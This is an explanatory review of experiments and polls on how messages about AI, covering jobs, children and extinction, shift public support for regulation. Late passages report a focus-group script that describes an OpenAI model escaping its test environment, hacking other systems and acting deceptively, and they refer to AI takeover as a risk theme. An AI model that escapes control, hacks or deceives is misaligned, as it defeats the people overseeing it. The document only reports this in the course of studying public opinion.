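An opinion is sociotropic if it depends on what a person thinks is happening to society, and egotropic if it depends on what is happening to that person. Economists and political scientists have often explained support for welfare programmes in egotropic terms. In this account, a new technology makes workers fear for their jobs, so they want unemployment benefits as insurance.

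*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested this account by varying people's experience with AI instead of the messages they received about it. In July 2023, 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts did three office tasks, including improving an email about a dispute at work and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

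The people who used ChatGPT were no more worried about losing their own jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to consider it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they were more supportive of government help with retraining and placed themselves further left politically.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to do well but wanted the government to help people who would not. They list several reasons why someone with a safe job might want this. People are generally more willing to help others whose hardship is not their fault. Self-interest can also play a part, since mass unemployment harms people who keep their jobs. In very unequal regions, for instance, rich people who fear crime are more likely to support redistribution.

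The explanation is plausible but not well established. Haslberger and colleagues did not preregister it, and they did not ask participants how they thought AI would affect other workers. It also fits a little awkwardly with the finding that the people who supposedly became more concerned about others became more positive about AI in general. The increase in support for retraining came entirely from men.

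Support for "rules" is too broad a category, because using ChatGPT in this experiment increased support for helping workers but reduced support for restricting AI.

### Warnings about jobs

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told people how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. They expected this information to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job it described. On average, opinions moved only modestly, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI, as predicted. Perhaps a warning feels personal only to readers who can already picture how AI would do their work.

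Making the danger seem closer in time had little effect on policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. Taken together, the forecasts slightly increased worry about unemployment but did not meaningfully change support for retraining or a universal basic income. The university's summary is inconsistent about which date caused the most worry. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. According to another, only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect, possibly because readers found it more believable.

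The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), found a clear effect on policy support. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and a balanced version combined the two. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in percentage points.

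| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene (64% in the control group) | Willing to sign a petition (45% in the control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to AI or automation. Battiston and colleagues interpret this as sociotropic concern. Their evidence is better than the ChatGPT experiment's because their message was about the whole economy and they asked people about their own risk as well as policy.

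Support for political action did not closely match support for particular policies. Even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps any political statement about AI reminds people that governments have options.

Showing people concretely how AI endangers their own jobs can also affect their policy views. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues describe, workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Earlier research in Spain, described by Haslberger and colleagues, similarly found that information about technological risks increased support for slowing the technology down but not for compensating workers.

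So personal framing may still be persuasive. An accountant has little reason to rethink anything after reading a date in a paragraph of text, but a video of a model preparing accounts is fairly specific evidence. The experiments used different policies, countries and kinds of message, so they can't show that societal warnings are always more persuasive than personal ones. But they show that people can change their minds about what the government should do without first fearing for themselves.

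### From opinions to signatures

Battiston and colleagues also let participants choose one of three petitions, again optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and gave them a link at the end of the survey to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did. More than half of the people who signed chose the balanced petition.

The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should intervene, but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The balanced statement also raised demand for intervention, but it reduced willingness to sign. Someone who has just read that the future is uncertain may want the government to pay attention but hesitate to sign a specific demand.

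About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy views. With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 7 points, but it would probably have missed the original 6.7-point effect if that had shrunk by half. The effect may have faded without disappearing, especially since Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had given people other political news to think about.

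### Jobs and children first, extinction last

The best-known evidence against talking about extinction comes from the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risks. Trippenbach and Scala of the foundation, with co-authors from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

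The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling more often than as the least. The method prevents people from giving every message a high mark, which is a common problem with rating scales.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues summarise existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people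 aged 18 to 24.

These scores are relative. A reader who would rate four messages at 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7 out of ten must still pick the last one as least compelling. Extinction messages therefore did worse than messages about jobs, but they may still have had an effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing people who read an extinction message with people who read nothing.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, because people picked its other messages as best and worst almost equally often.

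The survey was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But participants only chose between sentences on a screen, and Battiston and colleagues' experience with petitions suggests that such choices can differ widely from what people do. Trippenbach and colleagues campaign for stronger regulation, which is a reason for caution about their claim that this strategy would bring it about. But they take the danger of extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look bad.

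Trippenbach and colleagues say the score was low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. The test did not cover any of these explanations. They also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war. They argue that the film worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

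The more successful themes had identifiable victims and familiar harms, whether or not the reader was one of the likely victims. The results don't divide neatly between personal and societal messages, since extinction would kill every reader and a message about children is personal only to some. People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to the themes of jobs and children, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Both groups seem to have been thinking about other people, as some Americans did when they responded to appeals to protect their community early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

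### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings distract from problems such as biased software and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

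Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers of these headlines also became slightly more worried about AI's ability to cause immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

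This is good evidence against the claim that a reader who starts to worry about extinction will stop worrying about bias. But the critics' argument is partly about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings, so extinction could crowd out other subjects even if readers stayed just as concerned about them. An experiment in which researchers choose what people read can't measure this competition for attention.

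Hoes and Gilardi found that people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, which is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's ranking. But people thought both would have about the same impact if they happened, even though human extinction would clearly be a larger loss than a wave of misinformation. Participants may have struggled to express the difference on a scale that stops at 10, or they may not have thought much about the size of the harm.

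Warnings about catastrophe can also increase support for rules. A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or no article. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimate of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

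All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest on average after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. But support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article. People may want to stop development if they think the danger is extreme, but support regulators if they think regulators can manage it. Johanna describes the work as highly imperfect, with too many outcomes and no strong hypotheses, so the exact pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

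### Concern about human survival

When asked in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

This is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's test, because the poll measures how many people have a concern, while the forced choice measures which message they find most compelling. A person can be somewhat concerned about human survival but very concerned about a daughter who spends every evening talking to a chatbot. That person would belong to the 73% and still choose the message about children. Opinion may also have changed in the eleven months between the two.

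The poll also does not show that concern about survival causes support for rules. Evidence from focus groups suggests that many people would support the rules even without that concern. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message as they hear it. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

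The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable effect, and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

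Focus groups are useful for learning how people reason, but not for estimating the size of an effect. Different people may have attended the two rounds, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber" because users did not think this was happening to them. This is another instance of the gap between the harm people expect for society and for themselves. The new claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which listeners can accept without admitting that they have become less intelligent, did much better.

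The sessions also support the earlier suspicion that people who report "concern" want different things. Conservatives were more worried than liberals that China would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives also accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general.

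Messages have less room to increase support for AI rules when support is already high. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found in a seven-country experiment that citizens strongly support regulating AI, and nearly two-thirds of Battiston and colleagues' control group wanted intervention before reading anything. For such people, a message may affect how much priority they give to AI more than it affects which side they take. In a 2025 survey of five countries by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

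### Making a distant danger feel close

If personal experience makes a danger seem real, imagining a disaster might also help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to help people do this. It asks people about their lives, invents the start of an event that affects them, and suggests phrases while they write the rest of the story. The paper's two experiments were about science funding and satellite security, so they provide only indirect evidence about messages on AI risk.

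In the science experiment, which had 1,007 American participants, some participants used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the satellite experiment, which had 894 participants, some used it to write about a cyberattack that disrupted their daily lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these groups with people who read a professionally written story and people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

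The effects in the table are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.38 means the average person in the personal-story group scored higher than about 65% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.90 means they scored higher than about 82%.

| Outcome | Compared with a professional story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
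| Satellite security: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they substantially changed policy views only on satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding is more polarising. Familiarity probably also mattered. Among people who knew little about science funding, support was 0.32 higher after the personal story than after the professional one, while among people who knew more there was almost no difference.

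Some of the contrast may come from the design. The researchers measured policy support with two questions in the science experiment, then used seven in the satellite experiment after the first two had shown only a weak effect. The professional satellite story also described the everyday effects of an attack, as the personal stories did, while the professional science story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. The science stories therefore differed in content as well as in how personal they were.

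The satellite result is probably more relevant to AI dangers that are new to people, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The science result may be a better guide to AI subjects on which people already have firm opinions. These experiments don't show whether AI as a whole is more like a new danger or a subject people have already made up their minds about, or how long the effects would last.

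### Effective and informative messages

The table lists what researchers measured in the studies of AI and in the As-If Machine experiments. A dash means the outcome was not among the main ones they reported.

| Study | Attention | Worry about oneself | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and Witko | – | – | Regulation |
| Haslberger and colleagues | – | Losing one's job | Social programmes, limits on AI |
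| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | – | Losing one's job | Limits on automation, retraining, basic income |
| Battiston and colleagues | – | Losing one's job | Intervention, specific policies, petitions |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Internet searches | – | Most compelling message |
| Hoes and Gilardi | – | – | Petitions and governance, in the first two experiments |
| Johanna | Plans to read or talk about AI risk | – | Regulation, a pause |
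| Engagious | – | – | Six policies |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | – | How close the risk felt | Science funding, satellite security |

The table has no column for accurate belief because none of these studies tested whether a message about AI made people's beliefs more accurate. Battiston and colleagues came closest by checking what people knew before showing them a statement. Only 24% knew that language models work by prediction, and about 12% could say roughly how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers, with most people guessing too high. The researchers did not ask again afterwards, so a statement could have increased support for intervention without correcting any of these mistakes.

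Judging messages by how much they raise worry can make an informative message look like a failure. Suppose the true chance of some harm is 5%, but half of an audience believes it is 1% and the other half believes it is 20%. A message that convinced everyone of the correct figure would lower the average estimate from 10.5% to 5%, so a campaigner who measured only average worry would reject it. A message that raised everyone's estimate by 10 points would look like a success, although it would leave both groups further from the truth.

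Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They expect the story of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit, to make people think that such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI a more important political issue. Raine's death is a good reason to examine how chatbots respond to people in distress. But his story doesn't show how many other users are in similar danger, and the right size of the response depends partly on that number.

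The As-If Machine has the same limitation. Its stories assume that the disaster has already happened, so a participant learns what a satellite failure might be like but not how likely one is. The system can therefore make even a very unlikely disaster feel close.

An effective message can also be informative. The Hugging Face incident gave focus group participants an example of a model getting around its controls, which the chief executives' warnings had not. The incident was relevant evidence that such a failure is possible, but weak evidence about the chance of extinction. Several participants responded by mentioning films such as *Terminator*. Asking them a week later what the model had done would show whether they had learned about the incident or only remembered the films.
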